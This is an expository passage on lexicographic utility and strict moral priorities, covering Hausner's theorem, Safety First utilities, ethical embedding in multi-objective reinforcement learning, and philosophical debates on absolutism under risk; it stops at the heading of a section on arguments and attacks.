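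### Hausner's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility themselves, as *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) notes. Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in 1954, building on results that he had published with Wendel two years earlier. He dropped continuity and kept the other three axioms. Preferences satisfy those three if and only if there is a utility function whose values are vectors,

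$$u(p) = \big(u_1(p), \dots, u_d(p)\big),$$

such that each component is an expected utility and $p \succsim q$ exactly when $u(p)$ is lexicographically at least as great as $u(q)$. With $d = 1$ this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. (If there are infinitely many outcomes, the vector may need infinitely many components, although Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem only for finite $d$.)

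No single number can represent the lexicographic order on pairs $(x, y)$ of real numbers. If one could, each value of $x$ would need its own interval on the number line, separate from all the others. Each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more real numbers than fractions. Hausner's theorem goes further and shows that, as long as the first three axioms hold, any preferences that a single number cannot represent have this ranked form.

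The utility vector is unique up to transformations $u \mapsto Au + b$, where $A$ is a matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it. With two components, this means

$$u_1' = a\,u_1 + b_1, \qquad u_2' = c\,u_1 + d\,u_2 + b_2, \qquad a, d > 0.$$

We can add any multiple of the higher component to the lower one without changing the ranking, but never the lower to the higher, because the lower one matters only when the higher ones tie.

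Even this theory does not cover an absolute ban on stealing, which treats any chance of theft as equally wrong, because such a ban also violates independence. In the second hour, Hal can steal the insulin, with an expected utility of −5, or wait, with −6. If the ban comes first, he waits. Suppose a coin toss precedes this choice, and on heads he will steal regardless. Both of his plans for tails now carry some chance of theft, so they tie under the ban, and he chooses by expected utility and steals on tails too. This violates independence because what happens on heads has changed what he should do on tails. If he ranked plans by the expected number of thefts instead, he would wait on tails with or without the coin toss, and Hausner's theorem would apply.

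### From lotteries to sequences

Hausner's theorem is about final outcomes, whereas an agent in an MDP lives through a sequence of events. Shakerinava and colleagues treat each whole sequence as an outcome and add an axiom that they call memorylessness. Let $e \cdot p$ be the lottery in which event $e$ happens first and lottery $p$ follows. For every event $e$, one of two things must hold:

- $e \cdot p \succsim e \cdot q$ exactly when $p \succsim q$, for all $p$ and $q$, so that $e$ leaves preferences about the future unchanged; or
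- $e \cdot p \approx e \cdot q$ for all $p$ and $q$, so that nothing after $e$ matters. Such an event is terminal.

They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and Hausner's three if and only if the utility of a sequence obeys the recursion

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the rest of the sequence, $r(e)$ is a vector of rewards and $\Gamma(e)$ is a matrix of the same kind as $A$ above, or zero if $e$ is terminal. The empty sequence has utility zero.

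The recursion holds because the utility vector is unique up to a transformation $Au + b$. If putting $e$ in front leaves all preferences unchanged, then $u(e \cdot \tau)$ and $u(\tau)$ represent the same preferences, so $u(e \cdot \tau) = \Gamma(e)u(\tau) + r(e)$ for some matrix $\Gamma(e)$ and vector $r(e)$. When the utility has a single component, $\Gamma(e)$ is a number that scales the value of the future, like the discount factor in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can vary from event to event. A further axiom about delay reduces $\Gamma(e)$ to one fixed discount factor.

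The memorylessness axiom rules out much the same views as the assumption of additive moral worth, including the view that harm should fall evenly on Hal and Carla. These views still violate the axiom if the state records past harm, because the axiom concerns preferences over sequences of events and must hold however the states are defined.

### Safety first

Hausner's theorem does not tell us how many components a given set of preferences needs. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a simple case in which there are two. Suppose there is an outcome $o^\dagger$, a catastrophe, such that for all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

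$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \prec q.$$

They call this axiom Safety First. Even the worst safe lottery is better than the best one mixed with the slightest chance of catastrophe. If the first three axioms hold in general and continuity holds among safe lotteries, the utility of a lottery that is safe with probability $\alpha$, and gives the safe lottery $p$ in that case, is

$$u = \big(\alpha - 1,\; \alpha\, u'(p)\big),$$

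where $u'$ is an ordinary utility function for safe lotteries. The first component is minus the probability of catastrophe.

One of their examples is a lottery that gives $o^\dagger$ with probability 1/3, $x$ with probability 1/2 and $y$ with probability 1/6. It is safe with probability 2/3, and if it is safe, the chances of $x$ and $y$ are 3/4 and 1/4. Let $x$ be worth 8 and $y$ be worth 4, figures chosen here for illustration. The expected utility given safety is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, and the utility of the lottery is

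$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - 1,\; \tfrac{2}{3} \times 7\right) = \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\; \tfrac{14}{3}\right).$$

A lottery with a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe and otherwise a safe outcome worth nothing has utility (−0.33, 0). It is better than a lottery with a one-third chance of catastrophe, because 0.33 is slightly less than a third.

For sequences, an event $e$ that is neither terminal nor catastrophic changes the utility of what follows to

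$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1 + u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

The factor $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe. If an event worth 5 comes before the lottery above and there is no discounting, the second component becomes 2/3 × 5 + 14/3 = 8. Adding 5 to each safe outcome gives the same value, 1/2 × 13 + 1/6 × 9 = 8. The 5 doesn't count if catastrophe follows, because every sequence that ends in catastrophe is equally bad.

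This last feature limits the axiom's use for moral priorities. If theft is Hal's catastrophe, waiting twice still ranks first, but once he steals, nothing that happens afterward counts, including whether Carla lives. Someone who puts avoiding theft above preventing death would still want Hal, if he steals, to take the insulin in the way least likely to kill her. Representing that preference requires Hausner's general form, which can count thefts in one component and deaths in another.

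### One policy for every starting state

If an ordinary MDP has finitely many states and actions and later rewards count for less, some policy is optimal from every starting state without using randomness or memory of the past. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that MDPs with lexicographic rewards share this property, so it does not depend on continuity.

The proof takes the objectives in rank order. We first solve the problem for the top objective alone and, in each state, keep only the actions that are optimal for it. Every policy that uses only these actions does equally well on the top objective, so we can then solve for the second objective within this smaller problem. We repeat this for each lower rank, and any action that remains in a state after the last rank is optimal there. Hal's two-hour problem has the same property once we count time as part of the state.

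The theorem requires every diagonal entry of $\Gamma(e)$ to be less than 1, so the future must be discounted at every rank. This is awkward for a strict priority on safety. With a discount factor of 0.9, an 11 per cent risk of catastrophe at the next step counts as 9.9 per cent and is preferable to a 10 per cent risk now. The Safety First utility does not discount its first component, whose entry is exactly 1, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. It seems possible to extend the theorem to this case in a finite problem, because an agent that always picks an action with the lowest attainable risk of eventual catastrophe does attain that risk.

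Constrained problems don't have the property at all. Suppose again that Hal minimises expected deaths with at most 0.4 expected thefts, and that he cannot randomise. If he starts in the first hour, his best plan is to wait and then take the insulin if he is still alive. He reaches the second hour with probability 0.4, so this plan involves 0.4 expected thefts and meets the limit. If he starts in the second hour, taking the insulin would mean one expected theft, so he has to wait. The right action in the second hour therefore depends on when the problem started.

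This also violates independence. Taking the insulin is unacceptable on its own, but it is the better choice as part of a plan in which Hal will probably die before he can take it. An agent may also have to randomise to use its full allowance, as Hal would. Excluding random policies, as Kolker and colleagues do, therefore does no harm under a strict ranking of expected rewards, but it may rule out better policies when there is a budget or when the agent allows slack at a higher rank.

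### A large enough weight

Everything so far concerns preferences over all possible lotteries, but an agent in a particular problem faces only the lotteries its own policies produce. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough if the environment is known and fixed.

Let $V_1$ be the higher objective, $V_2$ the lower one and $\pi^*$ the lexicographic winner. Suppose we maximise $wV_1 + V_2$ instead. Then $\pi^*$ beats a policy $\rho$ that does worse on the higher objective if

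$$w\,\big[V_1(\pi^*) - V_1(\rho)\big] > V_2(\rho) - V_2(\pi^*),$$

that is, if

$$w > \frac{V_2(\rho) - V_2(\pi^*)}{V_1(\pi^*) - V_1(\rho)}.$$

A policy that ties with $\pi^*$ on the higher objective places no condition on $w$, because the two are then compared on $V_2$ alone, as they should be. If there are finitely many policies, any weight greater than the largest of these ratios works. A cruder condition that needs less information is also sufficient: $w > D/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest non-zero gap between two policies on the higher objective and $D$ is the largest difference between any two on the lower one.

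With thefts ranked first, the ratios for Hal are 3.4/1 = 3.4 for taking the insulin now and 0.4/0.4 = 1 for waiting and then taking it. As before, he waits twice if the weight on thefts is above the larger ratio, 3.4. The cruder bound gives 3.4/0.4 = 8.5. Ranking all three policies correctly requires a weight above 5. At a weight of 4, waiting twice scores −8.4, taking now −9 and waiting then taking −9.6, so the last two are in the wrong order. This can matter because an agent that learns imperfectly may end up choosing between the second-best policy and the worst.

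The argument fails when the gap on the higher objective can shrink while the gain on the lower one does not. Suppose someone offers Hal help that has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a theft and otherwise brings the same expected utility as taking the insulin now. The ratio of gain to gap is 3.4/0.01 = 340, so an agent with a weight of 8.5 would accept. If the chance of theft is one in a million, the weight has to exceed 3.4 million for the agent to refuse. The weight needed depends on the chance of theft, and no single weight is large enough for every chance above zero.

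A single problem can cause the same trouble if the options are continuous. Let a driver choose any risk $x$ of hitting someone, and let the time saved be $\sqrt{x}$. The lexicographic choice is $x = 0$. With weight $w$, the driver maximises $\sqrt{x} - wx$ and chooses

$$x = \frac{1}{4w^2},$$

which is positive however large $w$ is. Small gaps do no harm by themselves. If Hal takes the insulin now with probability $q$ and otherwise waits twice, expected thefts can be as low as he likes, but the gain in utility shrinks in proportion and the ratio stays at 3.4.

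*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) proves the result for any finite number of ranked objectives. The proof starts from the bottom, combines the lower objectives into one reward that preserves their order, and then weights the top objective against that reward. The weights multiply with each rank, so if each objective needs to count about a hundred times as much as the one below, the highest of four has around a million times the weight of the lowest.

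In one example, an agent has four actions and ranks three values in the order third, first, second. The actions' rewards, listed from the first value to the third, are (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2). The third action ranks first because it ties with the second action at 8 on the top value and scores higher on the next. Weights of (10, 1, 100) reproduce the full ranking of actions, and so do the much smaller weights (3, 1, 4). Equal weights also select the third action, but they put the second action last instead of second.

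This is consistent with a well-known limitation of weights. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that a fixed set of weights can only find policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the attainable expected values. Hal's middle policy lies inside that boundary, so no exchange rate selects it. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues show that the winner of a lexicographic comparison in a finite problem is always on the hull, so the limitation never affects it.

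### Ethical embedding

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turned the large-weight argument into a method that they call ethical embedding. They start with an agent that has a goal of its own and an ethical objective. The ethical reward has two parts, a penalty $R_N$ for breaking norms and a bonus $R_E$ for praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if it does as well as possible on both parts, and ethical-optimal if, among ethical policies, it also does best on the agent's own reward $R_0$. The task is to find the smallest weight $w_e$ such that every policy that maximises

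$$R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E)$$

is ethical-optimal.

Such a weight exists if at least one ethical policy exists. The proof uses the fact that there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the weight can be increased until no unethical policy is optimal. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the same argument with a single reward for norm compliance.

The algorithm computes the convex hull, finds the two points on it with the highest ethical value, and solves for the weight on ethical value above which the first point scores higher than the second. It can ignore the other points because, on the hull, any weight that puts the first point above the second also puts it above the rest.

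Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, illustrate the method with the public civility game. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. It receives 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step. On the ethical side, it receives −1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin. Three policies lie on the hull:

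| Policy | Own goal | Ethical value | Optimal for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: ignore the other agent | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hit the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The ethical policy overtakes the regimented one when

$$0.59 + 0.24\,w_e > 1.43 + 0.12\,w_e,$$

which gives $w_e > 7$. With a weight of 7.1, an agent that used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 runs.

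The threshold of 7 depends on the scale of the ethical rewards and has no moral meaning of its own. In the 2021 version of the game, those rewards were ten times as large and the threshold was 0.7. The later article gives the weight as 0.71 at one point, apparently left over from the earlier version. With the later rewards, that weight would make the unethical policy optimal by a wide margin, so a scaling error can reverse the priority.

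The guarantee also requires that an ethical policy exist. Suppose a single moral value forbids Hal to steal and praises him for saving lives. No policy does best on both counts, so none is ethical in the required sense, and the guarantee does not apply. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately set genuine dilemmas aside. The 2023 version can handle Hal's case because it ranks the values, and a lexicographic winner exists whether or not they conflict. It treats the agent's own goal as one of the values, "achievement", which may not come first.

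In that version, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of values, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues still handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues apply the method to an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, achievement and comfort, and find that changing the order of the values changes its behaviour. In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (2025), Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues offer an approximate method for several agents that learn at once.

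Embedding still requires solving the ranked problem. In the 2023 algorithm, the designer extracts an ethical policy before computing the weights, and so already knows how the agent should act by then. The designer gains an environment in which an ordinary learning algorithm will arrive at that policy by itself. (A benchmark that scores agents on ranked norms uses large weights for a different purpose.) The weight is also specific to the environment for which the designer computed it. If the bin moves or a new shortcut opens, the gap between the best policy and its closest rival may change, and the old weight may no longer be large enough.

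## Strict priorities and small probabilities

Hausner's theorem shows that someone who puts keeping promises strictly before helping strangers can be consistent. Critics doubt that she can live by her priorities, because almost any action carries some chance of breaking a promise.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise this difficulty for absolutists, who hold that certain kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. In their main case, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Jackson and Smith ask how sure of his guilt one must be before shooting, if killing an innocent person is always wrong.

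In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the objection to every theory that gives one reason strict priority over another. Many absolutists would allow someone to kill an innocent person who threatens the lives of others, so he prefers to use Elizabeth Anscombe's view that nobody may ever punish someone they know to be innocent. But no court is completely certain of a defendant's guilt.

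### Three ways to treat a risk

Huemer considers a choice between two acts. Act A will certainly produce a large amount of some lesser good, but with probability $p$ it violates the higher demand. Act B produces none of the lesser good and certainly violates nothing. He sees three rules that a believer in strict priority might adopt:

- Zero risk tolerance: choose B whenever $p > 0$, however much good A would do.
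- Maximal risk tolerance: choose A whenever $p < 1$, provided it does enough good.
- A risk threshold: choose B if $p$ is above some level $t$ between 0 and 1, and choose A if $p$ is below $t$ and A does enough good.

Under zero risk tolerance, Anscombe's courts could never convict anyone. A strict duty to keep promises would go further and make every act open to you wrong, because you may have forgotten a promise you made years ago, and anything you do today has some chance of breaking it.

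Strict priorities among goods cause a similar problem. Derek Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, would be a change for the worse even if it brought people a great net benefit. Huemer points out that almost anyone, given training and a salary, has some chance of producing a masterpiece. The search for masterpieces could therefore use up all the money that people give to charity, leaving nothing for those whose lives are barely worth living.

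Maximal risk tolerance avoids these results, but only by making the priority useless. No donation is certain to produce a masterpiece and no verdict is certain to be wrong, so the higher demand would never affect a choice.

If acts are ranked by expected violations, lower considerations would almost never matter, because estimated risks are hardly ever exactly equal. This is so even if the ranking avoids the first problem by always leaving an act with the lowest risk to choose. Suppose one act has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a promise and helps nobody, while another has a 1.001 per cent chance and helps a million people. The first act ranks higher because its risk is lower by one in a hundred thousand.

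The yes-or-no ban on stealing fails in the opposite way. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that Hal, confused from lack of insulin, takes Carla's supply even though he had planned to wait. Every policy now breaks the ban, so they all tie, and the choice depends only on expected utility.

### Two acts at 4 per cent

The threshold rule is the most natural of the three. Courts convict when the remaining doubt is small enough, and few people worry about promises they have almost certainly never made. If the threshold is 5 per cent, one may shoot the skier when the chance that he is innocent is below that.

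Jackson and Smith object that such a rule breaks down over several acts. Suppose two skiers threaten two different groups, and each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The rule allows each shooting. But the chance that someone who shoots both will kill at least one innocent person is

$$1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784,$$

or 7.84 per cent, which is over the limit. With ten skiers the figure is 33.5 per cent, and with seventeen it passes one half. A different limit would not help. Two independent acts that each carry a risk of almost $t$ have a joint risk of almost $2t - t^2$, which is greater than $t$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1.

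This result violates a principle that Huemer calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong: if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. Suppose Susan, who works for a bomb squad, can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but the bomb will explode if she cuts both. Her case is not a counterexample, because the principle requires each act to be appropriate "whether or not" she does the other, and cutting the red wire is wrong if she also cuts the blue one. Shooting one skier, by contrast, has no effect on what happens when you shoot the other.

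If the priority requires acts instead of forbidding them, the threshold violates a companion principle, that two wrongs don't make a right. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away. Two struggling artists each need $10,000 to carry on, and each has a probability slightly below $t$ of producing a masterpiece with your support. Each grant on its own is a mistake, because the money would do more good among the poor. But the two grants together have a chance above $t$ of producing a masterpiece, so you ought to make both.

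### Intentions and individual rights

An absolutist might try to keep zero risk tolerance but forbid fewer things. According to the doctrine of double effect, one must never harm the innocent intentionally but may sometimes cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. A pilot who bombs a military target can perhaps be sure that he does not intend any civilian's death, even though he cannot be sure that no civilian will die.

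Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain even of their own intentions. Huemer thinks an absolutist could meet this point by forbidding only conscious intentions, but he sees a more serious problem when someone consciously intends to harm a person who may be innocent. The doctrine still needs a rule for how probable the person's innocence must be for the harm to be forbidden, and the same three rules are available.

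Forbidding only acts that aim to harm someone *as innocent* does not help. Any version of the doctrine worth defending has to condemn a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender, but under this narrower rule he could argue that his plan would have worked equally well if everyone in the city had been a soldier.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the threshold for theories that base duties on the rights of individuals. In such theories, the threshold limits the risk to each person. Each skier faces at most a 4 per cent chance of dying innocent, and the pair is not a further person with its own rights. It is therefore permissible to shoot either skier or both.

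This works only if the risks fall on different people. In the doctoral thesis *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) imagines one patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs its own drug. If every treatment has a 4 per cent chance of harming her, the chance that she suffers some harm is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5 per cent. A 5 per cent limit on the risk of harm would allow each treatment but forbid the full course. One could insist that the course is a single act, or that it is three, but then whether the doctor may treat her would depend on a metaphysical question about how to count acts.

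Huemer's further objection uses the case of Joe, a soldier in a just war who can choose among three tactics. Each would end the war and save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant. He can bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all non-combatants or all combatants. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

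| Tactic | Greatest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 |

If nobody may face a risk above 10 per cent, only the first tactic is forbidden. If Joe had to choose between the brother and the cities, he would have to destroy a city. Spreading a risk over enough people keeps each person's risk within any such limit, even when it is certain that many of them will die.

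### Judging whole plans

The limit could instead apply to all of the agent's actions taken together. Someone who faces the two skiers may then shoot either but not both. This removes the contradiction, because it is no longer true that shooting the first is acceptable whether or not one shoots the second. It also means that ten people die although the evidence against both skiers is equally strong.

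Huemer thinks this approach loses its appeal once a policy covers many acts. Suppose courts convict only if the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, that is one chance in 20,000, far stricter than any real court. If every conviction carried that much risk, the 1,026th would take the total risk above 5 per cent. After a million convictions, the expected number of innocent people punished would be 50. A limit on the whole series would therefore rule out criminal justice in any large society, unless the standard of proof or the limit were absurdly high.

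It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If other people's acts count, each jury must allow for the risks that all earlier juries have taken, and the standard of proof rises towards certainty. If only one's own acts count, the standard depends on the jurors' past verdicts. In Huemer's example, an ordinary jury needs a 95 per cent probability of guilt, but one that has already convicted a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need about 99 per cent, since 0.96 × 0.99 is about 0.95. Jurors on the same case could need different standards if they had served on different juries before.

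Another difficulty is that the probabilities attached to past acts change as news comes in. Suppose you shoot the first skier and then learn that he was guilty. The plan to shoot both carried a risk of 7.84 per cent at the start, but the remaining risk is now only 4 per cent. If the original risk still counts, you must let the second group die because of a danger that has passed. If only the remaining risk counts, you may shoot the second skier, and you could go on to shoot any number of skiers as long as each turned out to be guilty, even though you could not have adopted that plan at the start. And if you learn that the first skier was innocent, the chance that your series of acts contains a violation is 100 per cent whatever you do next, so a limit on the whole series gives you no further guidance.

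What an agent may do therefore depends on where the plan begins, as it did when Hal had a fixed allowance of expected thefts. An agent who counts only future risks can treat the next act as the start of a new plan.

Sometimes every option exceeds the limit. Patrick Hawley proposed in 2008 that an absolutist should first eliminate all options above the limit and then choose among the rest by some other rule, such as expected utility. Lee-Stronach replies with the case of a doctor who must treat thirty patients, each of whom has a 90 per cent chance of responding well to drug A. The others respond well only to drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. The chance that A suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so giving it to everyone is about 96 per cent likely to harm somebody. A limit of 95 per cent eliminates this option. It also eliminates giving B to some or all of the patients, which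 is even more likely to harm somebody because B is probably wrong for each of them. Hawley's first step therefore leaves the doctor no options, although any sensible doctor would give all thirty patients A.

### Comparing risks instead of forbidding them

The doctor should give A because the alternatives are worse. A fixed limit on each option cannot reflect this comparison, and Lee-Stronach's defence centres on that point. He distinguishes two kinds of absolutism. Under option absolutism, whether an act is forbidden depends only on the act itself, including its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under relational absolutism, it also depends on what else the agent could do.

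He accepts that the critics are right about option absolutism. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, considers a society that can secure its future happiness by running a small risk, every week, of causing an innocent child to live in torture. He proves that no theory of the option kind can meet all four of these conditions:

- It gives a verdict on every act that has a moral property.
- It forbids some acts that are not certain to violate a constraint.
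- It permits some acts that might violate one.
- It treats morally equivalent acts alike.

The second and third conditions require the theory to set a limit on probability or some other measure of risk. Permissible risks can then add up until a series of acts has the same prospects as a single act that the theory forbids. The society's conduct is acceptable when described week by week but not when described as a whole. An option absolutist could still claim that acts have one correct level of description, or that a series always has moral properties that a single act lacks.

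A second proof in the thesis relies on dominance, the principle that one should choose an act that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. Suppose a doctor's theory forbids drug C outright because it is too dangerous, although it sometimes cures. If the only other choice is drug D, which always kills, dominance requires C, but the theory still forbids it.

Lee-Stronach doubts that many absolutists hold the option view. He rejects the premise that a believer in strict priority must judge each act by its own risk, whatever the alternatives. In *Moral Priorities Under Risk* (2018), a version of which is a chapter of the thesis, he instead ranks options by lexicographic expected value, which requires giving up the continuity axiom. An agent who ranks options this way is never paralysed, because some option always has the fewest expected violations or ties for the fewest. The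 doctor gives all thirty patients A, since the expected number harmed is 3 with A and 27 with B.

This answers the charge that everything is forbidden, but it does not resolve the problem in Huemer's original choice. Act B carries no risk there, so it ranks higher at every positive $p$, just as it does under zero risk tolerance. Lee-Stronach discusses this as the Low Risk Problem. The remedy for the lexicographic model is to give a risk priority only if its probability is high enough. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists Lee-Stronach among several philosophers who let absolutists ignore small enough chances of violating a duty.

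But a minimum probability raises the problem of the two skiers again. Lee-Stronach thinks the answer depends on whether a theory requires concern for particular people or for people in general. In the first case, the agent may ignore both risks, because each skier's 4 per cent falls below the minimum. In the second, the agent has to consider the combined risk of 7.84 per cent. Either answer is consistent once the theory specifies which concern it requires, although the example of the patient with three conditions shows that concern for particular people does not settle every case.

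More recent work revives lexicographic utilities for public policy. Bartha and DesRoches, and later Steel and Bartha, interpret the precautionary principle as an instruction to maximise them, with avoiding catastrophe as the first priority. Stefánsson replies that any such model permits cycles of choice, leads to paralysis, or gives extreme importance to the smallest difference in value possible in the situation. The last problem arises, for instance, when harms form a scale from a mild headache to death with only tiny steps between them. If death has strict priority over headaches, and the ranking is complete and consistent, then at some step a barely worse harm must outweigh any number of the harms just below it.

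### A ceiling on the lesser good

Huemer recommends giving up strict priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has finite weight $W$, a violation with probability $p$ has weight $pW$, so small risks get little weight without a special rule. Justice and rights can still matter a great deal, but enough of any lesser good can outweigh them.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, reject that last step. They use orthodox expected utility theory to defend the view that one should always save a life rather than prevent any number of mild, temporary headaches. Each further headache prevented can add less value than the one before, so the total approaches a ceiling below the value of a life. The life then has finite value, but no number of headaches outweighs it. This is compatible with Huemer's definition of strict priority, which covers only what an agent knows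 for certain.

In an example from Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10 and curing a vast number of headaches is worth about 5. Suppose you can give $1,000 either to a charity that cures headaches or to one that has a 1 per cent chance of saving somebody from malaria. The second gift is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so you should cure the headaches. If 5 is the ceiling, the life wins against any number of headaches once the chance of saving it reaches one half. In general, if $B$ is the ceiling, this happens at

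$$t = \frac{B}{W}.$$

The theory therefore contains a risk threshold, which follows from the two values and needs no separate rule. Continuity also holds, so the theory requires no change to ordinary decision theory. However, life has strict priority only above the threshold. Someone who wants that priority to hold at lower probabilities has to set a lower ceiling on headaches.

The bounded view can also accommodate two acts that each have a 4 per cent chance of killing someone. Suppose the ceiling is 0.5, which gives a threshold of 5 per cent, and each act cures enough headaches to almost reach the ceiling. One act alone is worth about 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so it is right. The two together are worth about 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so doing both is wrong. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, because the second act is right only if you don't do the first. After the first act, the value of curing headaches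 is already close to the ceiling, so the second adds a risk of death and almost no benefit.

This reasoning assumes that the headaches already cured still count when you consider the second act. Lee-Stronach tests the assumption by supposing that you have another $1,000 to donate. If the earlier donation counts, a second one to the headache charity adds only about 0.001, and you should try to save the life. If it does not count, the second donation is worth about 5 again, and you should cure more headaches. The bounded view does not determine whether the earlier donation counts. Lazar and Lee-Stronach accept that their defence needs a principled account of whether to judge single acts or series of acts.

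Neither valuing every act separately nor valuing all acts together is satisfactory. Suppose acts are valued separately, and let curing $n$ headaches be worth $5n/(n+1000)$. A single donation that cures a million headaches is worth just under 5. If the donor pays in three equal instalments, each is worth about 4.985 and the total is 14.96, which is more than the value of saving a life for certain. Splitting the donation would therefore remove the priority of saving a life over curing headaches. If all acts are valued together, the value of treating a headache today depends on all the headaches that the donor, or perhaps the whole of humanity, has ever cured.

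In a separate article, Seth Lazar tries to base a middle way on the respect owed to each person. A donor who has already helped the headache sufferers and helps them again is asking the person at risk of malaria to give up another chance of rescue. That may be unfair to her, so the first gift matters when judging the second. Lee-Stronach thinks this is a good reason to count the gifts together, but not to set a ceiling, because in a single choice nobody has been passed over before, and enough headaches could still outweigh the life.

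Lee-Stronach's own proposal extends over time a principle of Alex Voorhoeve's, that one should disregard any claim to be helped that is much too weak to compete, one to one, with an opposing claim. Acts count together if the claims they serve compete for the same resources, including claims that the agent will only later be able to meet. For example, ambulance crews do not spend quiet afternoons moving furniture, because someone may soon need them. Past acts count only if the people concerned still have claims. The donor therefore considers the second $1,000 together with the first if it could help the same people, but separately if everyone involved is new.

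So a plan begins with the claims that are still open, which is better than starting the count at birth or at the latest decision but leaves a version of the old problem. Imagine a donor who faces the malaria choice 500 times, with different people each time and money that she cannot keep for later. If she follows the theory, she cures headaches every time, and there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one of the gifts she rejected would have saved a life. Someone who thinks that lives as such come before headaches cannot accept this result, though someone who thinks that priority is owed to each person separately can, because no one person ever had more than a 1 per cent chance of rescue.

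## Choosing between policies when moral theories disagree

When utility and the ban on stealing share a rank, Hal needs another way to choose a policy. Kolker and colleagues adapt hypothetical retrospection, a procedure that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson designed for moral decisions under risk. The decision-maker imagines looking back on a choice from each of its possible outcomes and asks whether the choice was defensible, given what they knew at the time.

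### Looking back from every outcome

Hansson (2007) argues in *Hypothetical Retrospection* that maximising expected utility is unstable in practice, because it looks much less satisfactory once something has gone wrong. A company that has caused a serious accident rarely defends itself by saying that its policy was best on average. It either admits that it should have done more or blames someone else.

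Avoiding regret is not a good alternative. Suppose you decline to invest your savings in a risky company, and six months later it has made its shareholders rich. You may regret your decision and still think it was right, given what you knew. Hansson therefore judges a decision only by the information and values the agent had when she made it. The judgement covers everything that happened after the decision, not only the final state.

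Someone looking back on a decision may defend it by citing outcomes that did not occur, because she did not know which one would. Hansson imagines a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building, where it never goes off. The owner can defend the expense by saying that a fire might have broken out. If one had, he might have regretted not buying a far more expensive sprinkler system. But he could have replied that a fire was improbable and that the sprinklers would have used up money needed elsewhere.

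Nobody can examine every possible future, so Hansson recommends finding, for each option, the outcome in which it would be hardest to defend. If some option is acceptable from every outcome, one should choose it. If there is none, the agent faces what he calls a generalised moral dilemma. Let $f(a,v)$ be the degree to which option $a$ violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint $v$. The agent should then choose an option that minimises

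$$\max_v f(a,v).$$

The judgement from each viewpoint depends partly on how likely the other outcomes were, but the formula does not then weight the viewpoints by probability.

One objection is that if the procedure uses only present knowledge and values, we could judge the options directly instead. Hansson replies that imagining a concrete outcome makes people reflect more seriously and can change their conclusions. This reply depends on human psychology, so it gives no reason to program a computer to follow the procedure.

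### Arguments and attacks

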